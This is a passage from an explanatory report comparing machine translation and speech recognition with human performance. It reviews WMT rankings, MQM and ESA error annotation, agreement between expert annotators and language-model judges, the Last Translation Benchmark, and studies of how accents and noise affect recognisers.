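Like Microsoft's system, Facebook's rivaled human translators at WMT 2019. A year earlier CUBBITT, a Transformer system from Charles University, had outscored a professional agency's translation of news from English to Czech. CUBBITT's developers then ran their own test, asking professional translators and non-professionals to compare the system's translation with the agency's. Both groups found that CUBBITT's preserved the meaning better and the agency's was more fluent, but only the professionals preferred the agency's overall.

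### Accuracy against fluency in Czech

WMT's judges in 2018 saw sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues point out in *Transforming machine translation* (2020) that this can also penalise good human work. If a translator moves a detail from one sentence to the next, a judge who sees the sentences separately will find an omission in the first and an addition in the second. The team therefore repeated the comparison and showed judges the surrounding document, using only articles first written in English. Judges scored each sentence from 0 to 10 for adequacy, fluency and overall quality, without knowing which translation was the machine's. The table gives the share of sentences on which each translation scored higher; the rest were ties.

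| Judges | Quality scored | Machine higher | Human higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-professionals | Adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Six non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
| Six non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Six professional translators | Adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Six professional translators | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Six professional translators | Overall | 32% | 56% |

Every difference is significant except the non-professionals' overall preference. The professionals saw a wider gap in fluency, and a statistical model of the scores suggests that they also gave fluency more weight in their overall verdict. The two groups therefore disagreed about both how many faults each translation had and what makes a translation good.

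The machine's lead in adequacy is surprising because CUBBITT translated each sentence separately. Judges marked 11.7% of its sentences as wrong in the context of the article, compared with 5.2% of the agency's. But the agency's translators added, omitted or altered meaning more often. In a separate test on single sentences, nine of 15 participants, including three professional translators, could not reliably tell CUBBITT's translations from the agency's.

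The adequacy result depends on one agency's translations. Popel and colleagues, who built the system, acknowledge that agency translators work under time pressure and that highly qualified translators with unlimited time would probably do better. For WMT 2019, the organisers told the translation company not to add or remove information, and CUBBITT scored 86.9 against 91.2 for the human translation. More careful human work and the document context that WMT introduced that year may each explain part of that reversal. WMT collected only overall scores, so nobody could check whether the machine still led in adequacy.

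### From an overall score to a list of errors

Two judges can notice the same faults in a translation and still give it very different overall scores. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), judges mark each fault, and a formula weights the faults to calculate the score. Two EU projects developed MQM as a general framework between 2012 and 2018, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google adapted it for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

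The annotator, a professional translator, reads the source and the translation in document order and highlights each error. For each one, the annotator chooses a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does no such harm. A third severity, neutral, records a personal preference and costs nothing. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which is usually a sentence. The score is then

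MQM = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors scores 25, the worst possible result, and a perfect one scores 0.

In an invented example, a German sentence means "The clinic did not open its emergency department on Monday, a spokesman said", and a machine translates it as "The clinic has on Monday opened its emergency department a speaker said".

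| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" is missing | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
| "Has on Monday opened" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| "Speaker" for "spokesman" | Terminology: wrong for the context | Minor | 1 |
| No comma after "department" | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 7.1 |

If a second annotator accepts "speaker" and overlooks the comma, the second score is 6 and the average is 6.55. Punctuation is the only category that affects the points, but researchers can use the categories to calculate separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

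Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 as a compromise because it distinguished well between systems while keeping their ranking stable. They did not measure harm to readers. Under this formula, the missing "not" adds the same penalty as five awkward phrases.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), the simpler method used in most recent WMT evaluations, drops the categories and the formula. The annotator of the clinic sentence would mark the same four places and then choose an overall score, perhaps 40 out of 100. WMT ranks systems by that score, not by the marked errors. ESA is quicker than MQM, and Popov and colleagues cite median times of 34 and 49 seconds per segment. But ESA lets each annotator decide how much a missing "not" should lower the score, so personal priorities affect the score again.

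### What professional translators found in the WMT 2020 results

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-examine the best systems from WMT 2020. They evaluated 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, each in ten versions. Three of the German versions and two of the English ones were human translations. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and each segment was annotated by three of them, for a total of more than 100,000 annotations. Separate groups of crowd workers and professionals also rated the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where selected versions ranked under each method, with the MQM score in brackets.

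| Translation | WMT's judges | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human P (reworded) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Tohoku, best machine by MQM | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | Not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 (3.43) |
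| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 (3.62) |
| VolcTrans, best machine by MQM | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (5.03) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 (5.34) |

WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, but the professionals ranked it above every machine. Freitag and colleagues concluded that machine translation was still "far from human parity".

The two sets of ratings from 0 to 6 are the best evidence that expertise matters, because both groups used the same scale and could see the whole document. For English to German, professionals rated the best human translation 1.21 points above the best machine, while crowd workers rated it only 0.20 points above. Crowd workers gave even the weakest machine 4.85 out of 6, compared with 3.32 from professionals. Each segment had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating, but extra ratings make an average more precise without systematically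 widening the gap. The most likely explanation is that crowd workers missed many errors or forgave them.

The official WMT ranking also differed for other reasons. For Chinese to English, its crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source. This can bias judges towards translations that resemble the reference, as Toral warned about the same practice at WMT 2019. For English to German, the judges were researchers and translators rather than crowd workers, and fewer than half of an average system's segments had a usable rating.

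Crowd workers may also differ from experts because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. Freitag and colleagues give this explanation for the low ranks of Human P, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, with synonyms and different sentence structures. The crowd did rank it fifth and the professionals third, but its worst rank came from WMT's researchers and translators, so the preference may not be limited to amateurs.

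Mistranslated words and phrases accounted for most of the machines' disadvantage. From English to German, machines received 4.3 times as many penalty points for them as people did. People did worse than machines on additions in both language pairs, and on omissions when translating from Chinese to English. The Czech agency's translators made the same kinds of errors, but in the Czech test these were common enough to give the machine the overall lead in adequacy.

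### How far do experts agree?

Some experts are much stricter than others. Among the six who annotated the Chinese to English translations, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points and the strictest 6.27. That gap is wider than the 1.6 points between the best human translation and the best machine translation. The ranking could still be reliable because each expert annotated all ten versions of a document, so a strict expert penalised human and machine translations alike.

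Experts also miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected existing error markings in texts from WMT 2023. They did not know whether the markings were their own, a colleague's or a program's. The ranges in the table cover English to German and Chinese to English.

| Earlier markings | Kept unchanged | New errors added per 100 earlier ones |
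|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 81–83% | 30–41 |
| Another translator's | 62–67% | 55–59 |
| A program's | 48% | 174–202 |

When translators reviewed the errors they had marked, they deleted only about 10% of them but added three or four times as many, so in a single reading translators miss some of what they would themselves call errors. Independent translators also agreed more often after the review. Their implied judgments of whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another matched in 57% of cases before the review and up to 66% after it for English to German, and in 53% before and 57% after for Chinese to English.

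Some of that agreement could come from people accepting whatever is already marked. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false major errors in one document per language pair. Translators left 13% of these errors unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German, and one translator left 79%. Most evidently checked the markings, but a few trusted them too much.

The time evaluators spend also matters. In the English to Russian texts from WMT 2024 that Popov and colleagues re-examined, WMT's annotators had marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, in a median time of 34 seconds. In-house evaluators using the same ESA method took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Thirteen professional linguists, using a more detailed method, took more than six minutes and marked 4.66. The in-house evaluators did not need a translation qualification, so slower and more careful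 reading may account for much of the difference between them and WMT's annotators.

The extra time changed how the human translation compared with the machine translations. In WMT's scores, the human translation ranked third of eight on this sample, 1.4 points behind the Dubformer system. In the linguists' scores, both received about 83.9. Dubformer led by 2.8 points in accuracy and the human translation by 3.0 in fluency, so which was better overall again depended on how much weight each quality received. But marking more errors does not mean they are all real. The linguists marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators had found, and the in-house evaluators marked 52% of those the linguists had found.

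Even the same expert is not fully consistent. In the English to Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, when professional translators scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by an average of 8 to 14 points out of 100, depending on how many translations they saw at once. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when they saw one at a time, and third when they saw three or four. The experiment used only 97 passages, so chance could explain the change in rank.

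### Do language models agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

If experts are slow, expensive and inconsistent, a program might do the job instead. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four language models with human annotators, using MQM on web pages in 70 language pairs as well as WMT data. They measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha:

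α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers commonly require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues doubt that this threshold is realistic for such a subjective task. Agreement was below 0.667 in nearly every setting, both among people and between people and models.

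Almaghout and colleagues used ESA scores from WMT 2025 to make 44 comparisons, each for one language pair and one kind of text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in eight comparisons and significantly worse in 20. The models had particular trouble with minor errors, which matter more as translations improve. Newer models might do better, since the team ran the other three with little or no reasoning before they answered.

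A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. If one annotator is careful and the other careless, a mediocre model can agree with the careful one more often than the careless one does. Something similar probably happened for English to Hindi and English to Thai, where the two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other.

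The models made a more basic mistake when scoring Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions required a score of zero for using the wrong variety. People followed the instructions and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate.

Freitag and colleagues had found that most automatic metrics, which are specialised scoring programs, matched the professionals' MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) extended the comparison to other professional annotators in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*. They treated one set of MQM annotations as correct, then measured how closely other people and automatic metrics reproduced its ranking of translation systems, including the degree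 of confidence in the difference between each pair. A perfect match scores 100.

| Test set | Highest-scoring other human annotators | Leading automatic metric |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 96.5 | 86.8 (BLEURT-0.2) |
| English to German, 2022 | 94.5 | 94.9 (MetricX-23-QE-XXL) |
| English to German, 2023 | 93.5 | 94.5 (GEMBA-MQM) |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 80.1 | 86.1 (CometKiwi-XXL) |

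People were significantly ahead of the metric in 2020, the next two results were ties, and the metric was significantly ahead in 2024. However, the human annotators in the last row used ESA, while the standard was based on MQM annotations, so they may have lost points for using a different method. The 2023 comparison covered only 145 segments.

Proietti and colleagues think it is premature to claim parity. On the 2024 test, a program that assesses only fluency ranked the systems about as well as the human annotators did. The program doesn't check accuracy, so the test must have been too easy to distinguish a good evaluator from a poor one. Developers can also train a metric on annotations by the same people who set the standard. The metric may learn their habits, including which errors they tend to overlook, and so match their scores more closely than an independent translator who finds those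 errors.

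## How do large language models compare with human translators?

Large language models such as Gemini and GPT now lead most rankings of translation systems, although translation was not their main purpose. A dedicated translation network like Microsoft's 2018 system learned mostly from sentences paired with human translations, and it translated each sentence separately. A language model learns mostly from ordinary text without paired translations, so it depends less on existing translations. It can also process a whole article at once, which helps keep names and pronouns consistent, and it can follow instructions about tone or terminology. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who built a collection of hard texts called the Last Translation Benchmark, write that language models have partly solved two old problems, long inputs and the shortage of paired sentences.

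WMT changed its tests to suit large language models. It stopped splitting texts into sentences in 2024, and for 2026 it planned to give systems instructions with each text, such as following a glossary or reproducing a writer's slang. WMT (2026) warned participants that it would count failure to follow the instructions as a translation error.

### Human translations in the WMT rankings

WMT's annotators score the human reference as well as the machine translations, so its yearly results show where professional work ranks. In 2024, the reference was in the winning cluster, the top group with no significant differences, in 7 of 11 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues named Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best system that year, as it won in nine pairs, and described the best translations from English to Spanish as close to flawless. In 2025, the reference was in the winning cluster in only 6 of 15 pairs.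 In the other nine, annotators scored at least one machine translation system significantly higher than the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 pairs, according to Kocmi and colleagues.

The drop from 7 in 11 to 6 in 15 does not measure a year's progress, because the languages, texts and translators all changed. The 2025 texts were harder. For news, social media and speech, the organisers used a program to estimate each document's difficulty and kept those it rated hardest. They took their English news from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. The human references did worse than the year before, even though hard texts might be expected to favour people.

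WMT evaluated 60 systems in 2025, and the same model came first in almost every language pair. Luck is therefore not a good explanation for the cases where a machine translation beat the human one. It might have explained many of them if a different system had come first in each pair, because a single human translation was compared with the best of dozens of machine translations.

### Rankings by marked errors

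WMT also runs a few evaluations each year with MQM, in which annotators mark every error and its severity. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results for 2022 to 2024 and checked where the human translations ranked.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German (two translations) | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
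| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German (two translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

A human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available.

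Human translators did better in WMT's main results for 2024. These used ESA, in which annotators choose the overall score themselves, and they placed both human German translations and the human Spanish one in the winning cluster. The two sets of results need not conflict. A translation can rank eighth without being significantly worse than the leader, and ranks do not show the size of the gaps. The MQM table is therefore good evidence that human translators lost their clear lead in these languages, but weaker evidence that machines gained one.

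Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. These percentages are a poor guide to quality. The 2022 English to Chinese human translation ranked first even though annotators marked errors in 86% of its segments, while the 2024 English to Spanish one ranked eighth with errors marked in only 19%. Annotators went through the Chinese segments three times, which gave them more chances to find errors, and some annotators are stricter than others. Many of the marked errors also concern style, and style errors are almost never major.

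Wrong names are less common but more serious, because they can mislead readers and distort automatic scores. Kim and colleagues replaced names in good reference translations with other names and scored the same machine translations against both versions. Even MetricX-24-XXL, the scoring program least affected, gave the machine translation a higher score against the altered version in 23% of segments. When the team ranked nine systems against the altered references, the simplest program reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

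### Were the hired translations poor?

Human translations may have fallen in WMT's rankings because the ones it used were weak. In 2024 a different sponsor paid for each language pair, and the sponsors used different agencies. Before the evaluation, the organisers checked the human translations with a program based on GPT-4 that estimates how many errors a translation contains. The Russian and Hindi translations did worst. The Russian agency improved its work after seeing the scores, but the Hindi agency replied that its translations were flawless. Annotators later placed the Hindi translation in the third cluster. The check did not catch everything, since the Ukrainian translation passed it comfortably but also finished outside the winning cluster.

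The quality of human translations also seems to vary in the MQM results. In 2023, the human translation from Chinese to English ranked 12th of 16, while those in the other two language pairs came first. Machines are unlikely to have overtaken people so suddenly in only one pair, so the Chinese-to-English translation was probably poor. The two German translations from 2024 also differed considerably. Annotators found no errors in 288 segments of one translation, but they marked at least one error in 215 of the same segments in the other.

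People can still improve on a machine's work. In *LocQE* (2026), annotators compared machine translations of a sample of commercial texts with final versions that a person had edited. They preferred the edited version 61% of the time and the machine's 14% of the time. The result depends on how good the machine translation was, and an editor has the advantage of starting from it.

Poor agency work cannot easily explain all of the change. None of the four human translations in the 2024 MQM results came first, so poor work would have to be normal for that explanation to hold. Even then, the comparison would be useful to customers, because most of them buy agency work. Microsoft's 2016 comparison of its speech system with a transcription vendor's routine output was useful in the same limited way. By 2025, the leading models matched or beat ordinary agency translation in many of the languages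 tested. Nobody has run the translation equivalent of IBM's reply, which would compare the models with selected translators who had plenty of time and a second person to check their work.

### What WMT lost in 2026

Despite doubts about its reference translations, WMT mostly did not order better ones for 2026. Instead, it encouraged translators to edit machine output and left many language pairs without any human translation. It did include some translations that people had made from scratch, and these did well.

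*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores that WMT released for 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch ranked first of the 44 entries. Machine output edited by people ranked eighth when scores were averaged over segments, but second when they were first averaged within each document. The rank changed because a spoken document counted as a single segment, while a software document could have 37. Averaging by document therefore gives much more weight to speech, and people did best on speech.

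Both kinds of human translation scored 83.4 out of 100 on speech. Six strong systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged about 77, calculated from figures given by Kanojia and colleagues, though that average partly covers other languages. Speech recognition errors probably explain some of the gap, because systems could rely on the automatic transcript that WMT supplied with each video instead of the sound, while annotators judged the translations against the video itself.

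The overall human lead was probably small. Annotators did not score every entry on the same texts, so the ranks are only a rough guide, but Kanojia and colleagues' own entry allows an indirect comparison. It scored 5.7 points below translation from scratch on the segments the two had in common. In Icelandic and Estonian, which probably supplied most of those segments, it scored a little over three points below the average of the six strong systems. This suggests that the human translators were about two points ahead of those systems.

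Human translators' first place in 2026 does not reverse their defeats in 2025 either, because people translated from scratch in only a few language pairs. One list of entries for 21 pairs includes such translations from Czech to German and Vietnamese, and from English to Icelandic, Estonian and three languages with few speakers. It includes none from English to German, Chinese or Russian, where machines have had far more text to learn from, and no human translations of any kind for Chinese and Russian.

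Edited machine output is a poor substitute for human translation in a test of parity, because it combines the work of the machine and the person. If it ties with the raw machine translation, nobody can tell whether the person would have done better or worse alone. The errors that annotators marked in 2026 also suggest that editing and translating from scratch produce different translations. Translations from scratch had more errors per segment than edited ones (1.22 against 0.81) but slightly fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). The two kinds of translation mostly covered different language pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

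Automatic scoring would have hidden the human lead. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the source of the list of entries, the team behind *REBEAL* used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to mark errors in all the translations. Two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, had both kinds of human translation, and in each the program ranked the edited machine output first and the translation from scratch 15th. Writing before WMT released the human scores, the team suggested two explanations. The program might reward polish, or it might tolerate translations that stay close to the source and penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. The annotators' high scores for translation from scratch make the second explanation more likely, although those scores cover a different mix of languages.

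Ten of the 16 pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied had no human translation, so the team made substitutes by translating each document with seven language models and translation systems and keeping the version that automatic scoring programs rated highest. For ranking machines, the substitutes worked about as well as human translations. The team tested this on texts that also had a human translation made from scratch, scoring 30 systems by their overlap with each kind of reference and comparing the resulting rankings with the annotators'. Agreement was 0.83 for the substitutes and 0.82 for the human translations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

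The substitutes cannot be used to judge parity because they contain no human translations to compare with a machine's. They can also favour the systems that helped to make them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the chosen translations and overlapped with the substitutes more than any other system, but annotators scored seven systems above it. The selection of translations was also unreliable. An early version of the selection program picked about 150 documents in the wrong language, many in fluent Russian when they should have been in Kazakh or Belarusian.

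### Texts chosen because machines fail

The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar and colleagues released in September 2026, checks whether a translation avoids a particular mistake rather than how good it is overall. It contains 3,456 short texts and other items that current systems get wrong. Volunteers wrote or found the examples, which cover 109 languages.

A typical example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. To pass this example, a translation must not use a feminine word.

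To add an example, a contributor supplies a text and a correct translation, and the website shows how up to ten systems translate the text. The contributor then writes one or more rules describing what went wrong, and a language model checks every translation against these rules. The site accepts the example only if the contributor's own translation passes and no more than two of the ten machine translations do. Another contributor then checks that the mistake matters and that an expert translator could have avoided it.

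To compare systems, the team selected 911 of the hardest and most varied text examples. It also asked 22 people who had not written the examples to score translations of 317 texts, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translation | Examples passed | Human score, rules hidden | Human score, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor's translation | 99.8% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
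| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.6% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.2% | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The first column of figures is not a fair comparison of people and machines, because an example could enter the collection only if the human translation passed and most of the machine translations failed. That rule guaranteed a wide gap. A collection of sentences in which professional translators had dropped a word that machines kept would make people look much worse than machines. The 41.9% also does not mean that Gemini gets most ordinary sentences wrong. Contributors needed about ten attempts on average to find a valid example, even though they were looking for sentences that machines translate badly. Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate the quality a typical user would get.

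However, the examples are also hard for a system that contributors did not see. GPT-5.6 Luna was not used to select the examples, and it passed only 19.3% of them.

The contributors also had an advantage over the machines because each wrote both the translation and the rules, and so knew which difficulty the text contained. When the team showed language models the rules before they translated, their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some rules give away the answer, for instance by stating which sense of a word is correct, but so large a rise suggests that the models often had the necessary language skills and did not notice the problem. When the models wrote their own rules, the rate rose only to 12.9%. The team did not measure a fair human baseline, which would come from translators who had seen neither the rules nor the machines' mistakes.

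The scores people gave without seeing the rules come closest to an ordinary comparison. On texts selected because machines had failed on them, the human translations scored only 4.4 points higher than Gemini's, which may not be a reliable difference with 317 examples. Once the judges saw the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points. They may have overlooked real mistakes at first, as even professional annotators often do in a single reading. Seeing the rules may also have made them care about something they would otherwise have considered trivial. The mistake in the nurses example is clear enough, but other rules require a creative pun, and readers may reasonably disagree about how much a missing pun should lower the score.

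Language models were much worse judges when they had no rules to apply. The team asked six of them to rate the translations in general terms, and all six scored Gemini's above the human ones, whereas people concluded the opposite.

### Newer models and literary texts

The available comparisons on WMT's texts for models released in the autumn of 2026 come from automatic judges of this general kind. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) scored several of these models from 0 to 100 on the 2026 texts. GPT-6.1 Sol received 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, but it was also one of the two language models that did the scoring. A separate scoring method with a different judge also put DeepSeek ahead of the same three models, so bias toward its own translations probably doesn't fully explain its lead.

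Tencent's team did not score a human translation on the same scale, so its figures do not show how the newer models compare with people. These models are probably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were already close to the human translators in 2026. But a scoring program that scores machine translations above human ones that people prefer could not show whether the newer models have overtaken human translators.

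Evidence on literary translation is thinner still. Literary texts were the easiest kind for machines at WMT in 2025, which is unsurprising given the texts used. The organisers selected difficult news texts but had too few literary texts to do the same. The English literary material was the first two chapters of an amateur story from Archive of Our Own, and the organisers had chosen all their subjects so that annotators without special expertise could judge them.

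A study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation measured the variety of AI translations, not their quality. It found rich vocabulary and grammar in translations of literature, but not of news or poetry, and different models tended to produce similar translations. Rich vocabulary does not show that a novel is well translated, and readers would notice the similarity only across many books. To test parity in literature, readers would need to compare whole machine-translated works with published translations without knowing which was which.

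## Does parity in one language, accent or setting carry over to another?

A parity result applies to a particular language, group of speakers and kind of recording, and it may not hold for others. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, annotators scored the best machine translation from English to Russian almost 13 points above the human translation, but the best from English to Icelandic about ten points below the human one. In 2017, IBM's speech recognition system came close to human accuracy on Switchboard but not on CallHome.

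Most studies of this problem compare a machine's results on two groups of speakers, but testing a parity claim requires comparing the machine with people on the same group. Suppose a recogniser has a word error rate (WER) of 4% for Londoners and 12% for Glaswegians. If human transcribers have rates of 5% and 15%, the machine makes more errors on Glaswegian speech than on London speech, but fewer than people make on either. If the human rates are 5% and 6%, the machine makes twice as many errors as people on Glaswegian speech. Glaswegians have reason to complain in either case, but the parity claim is false only in the second.

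Few studies measure human error rates for comparison. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) measured them for American religious broadcasts. A recogniser's transcripts of about 600 clips had a word error rate of 5.14% against human transcripts. For 100 of the clips, a second human transcript differed from the first by 2.57%. The machine's error rate was roughly twice the human rate, though some of the difference may be due to transcription style. On other varied recordings, leading systems seem to have overtaken transcription services.

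### Accents and dialects

Recognisers tend to make more errors on accents and dialects that are scarce in their training data. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported lower accuracy on African American Vernacular English. Newer systems can still make many errors on regional speech. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on calls to two Scottish organisations. Its WER was 33.6% on calls to an advice charity in the north-east and 22.2% on calls to a housing association in the south-east, compared with 3.6% on a public collection of accents from the British Isles.

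Differences other than accent also contribute to this gap. The speakers in the public collection read sentences into a studio microphone, and Whisper may have trained on those recordings. The Scottish callers spoke freely about matters such as debt and housing, often over a poor line. The original Whisper already had a WER of 13.8% on Switchboard's American calls, so telephone conversation probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

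Further training on 46 or 47 hours of each organisation's own calls reduced the rates to 24.0% and 17.3%. Training on the other organisation's calls reduced them less, to 30.8% and 20.8%. The two sets evidently shared something that Whisper had not learned, perhaps the accent, the subjects or the sound of the line. Torgbi and colleagues used the human transcripts as the reference, so their figures do not show how many errors a second human transcriber would have made.

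Results for non-native English look better. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) tested five systems on speakers whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The lowest error rate was 5.4% for 2,400 sentences that 24 speakers read aloud, and 6.3% for a story that 22 of them told in their own words. These are match error rates, which include inserted words in the denominator and so are slightly lower than WER.

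McGuire described the result for read speech as approaching human accuracy, but the human error rate of about 5.8% came from audiobooks and American telephone calls, not from these speakers. Listeners might make more errors than that on an unfamiliar accent, or fewer if they shared the speaker's first language. The listener's background can matter a great deal, as it did for the Dutch listeners in Lippmann's survey.

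Small studies of accent also have trouble separating the effect of the accent from that of the individual speaker. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded one Australian, one Indian and one Northern Chinese speaker discussing research papers in English. OpenAI's Whisper service had a WER of 18.2% for the Australian and 9.6% for the Indian speaker, while Microsoft's Phi-4 had about 9% for both. With one speaker per accent, these figures cannot show that Whisper makes more errors on Australian English in general.

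Mixing accents in the same recording had no consistent effect. Adding the Chinese speaker lowered Whisper's error rate to 15.0% with the Australian speaker but raised it to 10.6% with the Indian speaker. Speeding up the recordings by half had a much larger effect. The error rate of CrisperWhisper, a recogniser designed for verbatim transcripts, rose from 5.1% to 25.6% on the Australian speaker. CrisperWhisper had the lowest error rates at normal speed, but Jin and colleagues had made their reference transcripts by correcting its output, so any mistake the correctors missed would have lowered its measured error rate.

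Some dialects cause far more errors than any of these accents. Mansoor and colleagues found that eleven dictation systems had WERs of 49% to 62% on Emirati Arabic, while the rates for several European languages were below 5%. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the apparent errors may be correct words that the reference spells differently. Two Emirati transcribers would also disagree about spelling, and measuring how much would show how far the systems are behind people.

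Error rates also vary widely among Chinese dialects. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a competition that covered 16 of them. Three leading systems got 24% to 32% of characters wrong in Hakka, compared with 16% to 21% in Chaoshan, another southern variety. Dialects that programs could identify reliably also tended to be easier to transcribe, but there were exceptions. A system can identify a dialect even if it has not learned enough of the words and pronunciations to transcribe it.

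### Noise

Noise is easier to study than accent because researchers can add it to a clean recording and play the result to both people and machines. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe noisy English recordings averaging 11 seconds each. The noise ranged from a tenth of the speech's power to nearly twice its power. Participants also heard the recordings without noise and after programs had tried to remove it, and they could pause and replay everything. The table gives average WERs, and the last column is for the noise-removal program that left the speech easiest for people to understand.

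| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Whisper Base | 2.6% | 14.6% | 17.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 28.8% |

Parakeet and the large Whisper model did much better than the listeners. In noise, the listeners made almost three times as many errors as Parakeet. The two older recognisers at the bottom did worse than the listeners. wav2vec 2.0 beat the listeners on clean speech, but in noise it made twice as many errors as they did, so testing it only on clean recordings would have given a misleading comparison with people.

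Removing the noise with a program increased the errors of Parakeet and Whisper, as it did for people, but reduced those of wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet. The difference probably comes from training. Parakeet and Whisper were trained on very large and varied collections that included noisy speech, and they can use the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. Noise-removal programs distort the voice, and the training collections probably included little speech processed this way.

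De Oliveira and colleagues write that Parakeet and Whisper outperformed people in every condition, but their figures contain exceptions. Whisper Base, a small version of Whisper, only matched the listeners in noise. On speech processed by the noise-removal program that damaged it most, Whisper Base had a WER of 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for people.

The scoring also hides Whisper's tendency to repeat a phrase in a loop, which produced a WER of more than 2,000% on one recording in a larger test. The team capped each recording's error rate at 100% so that such failures would not dominate the averages. The cap is sensible for comparing typical performance, but a user would want to know about the failures. The participants, by contrast, were told to mark speech they could not understand. A marked gap counts as an error just as a wrong word does, but it warns the reader that something is missing.

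The experiment is good evidence that modern recognisers can beat ordinary listeners at transcribing one speaker through noise. The participants came from "diverse backgrounds" and were apparently not professional transcribers, who might have done better. The sentences in each recording were largely unrelated, so listeners lacked context they would normally have. The original recordings had one speaker in an echo-free room, so the results are little evidence of how recognisers compare with people when microphones are distant or speakers talk over one another, as happens in meetings.

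### A speaker whom strangers could not understand

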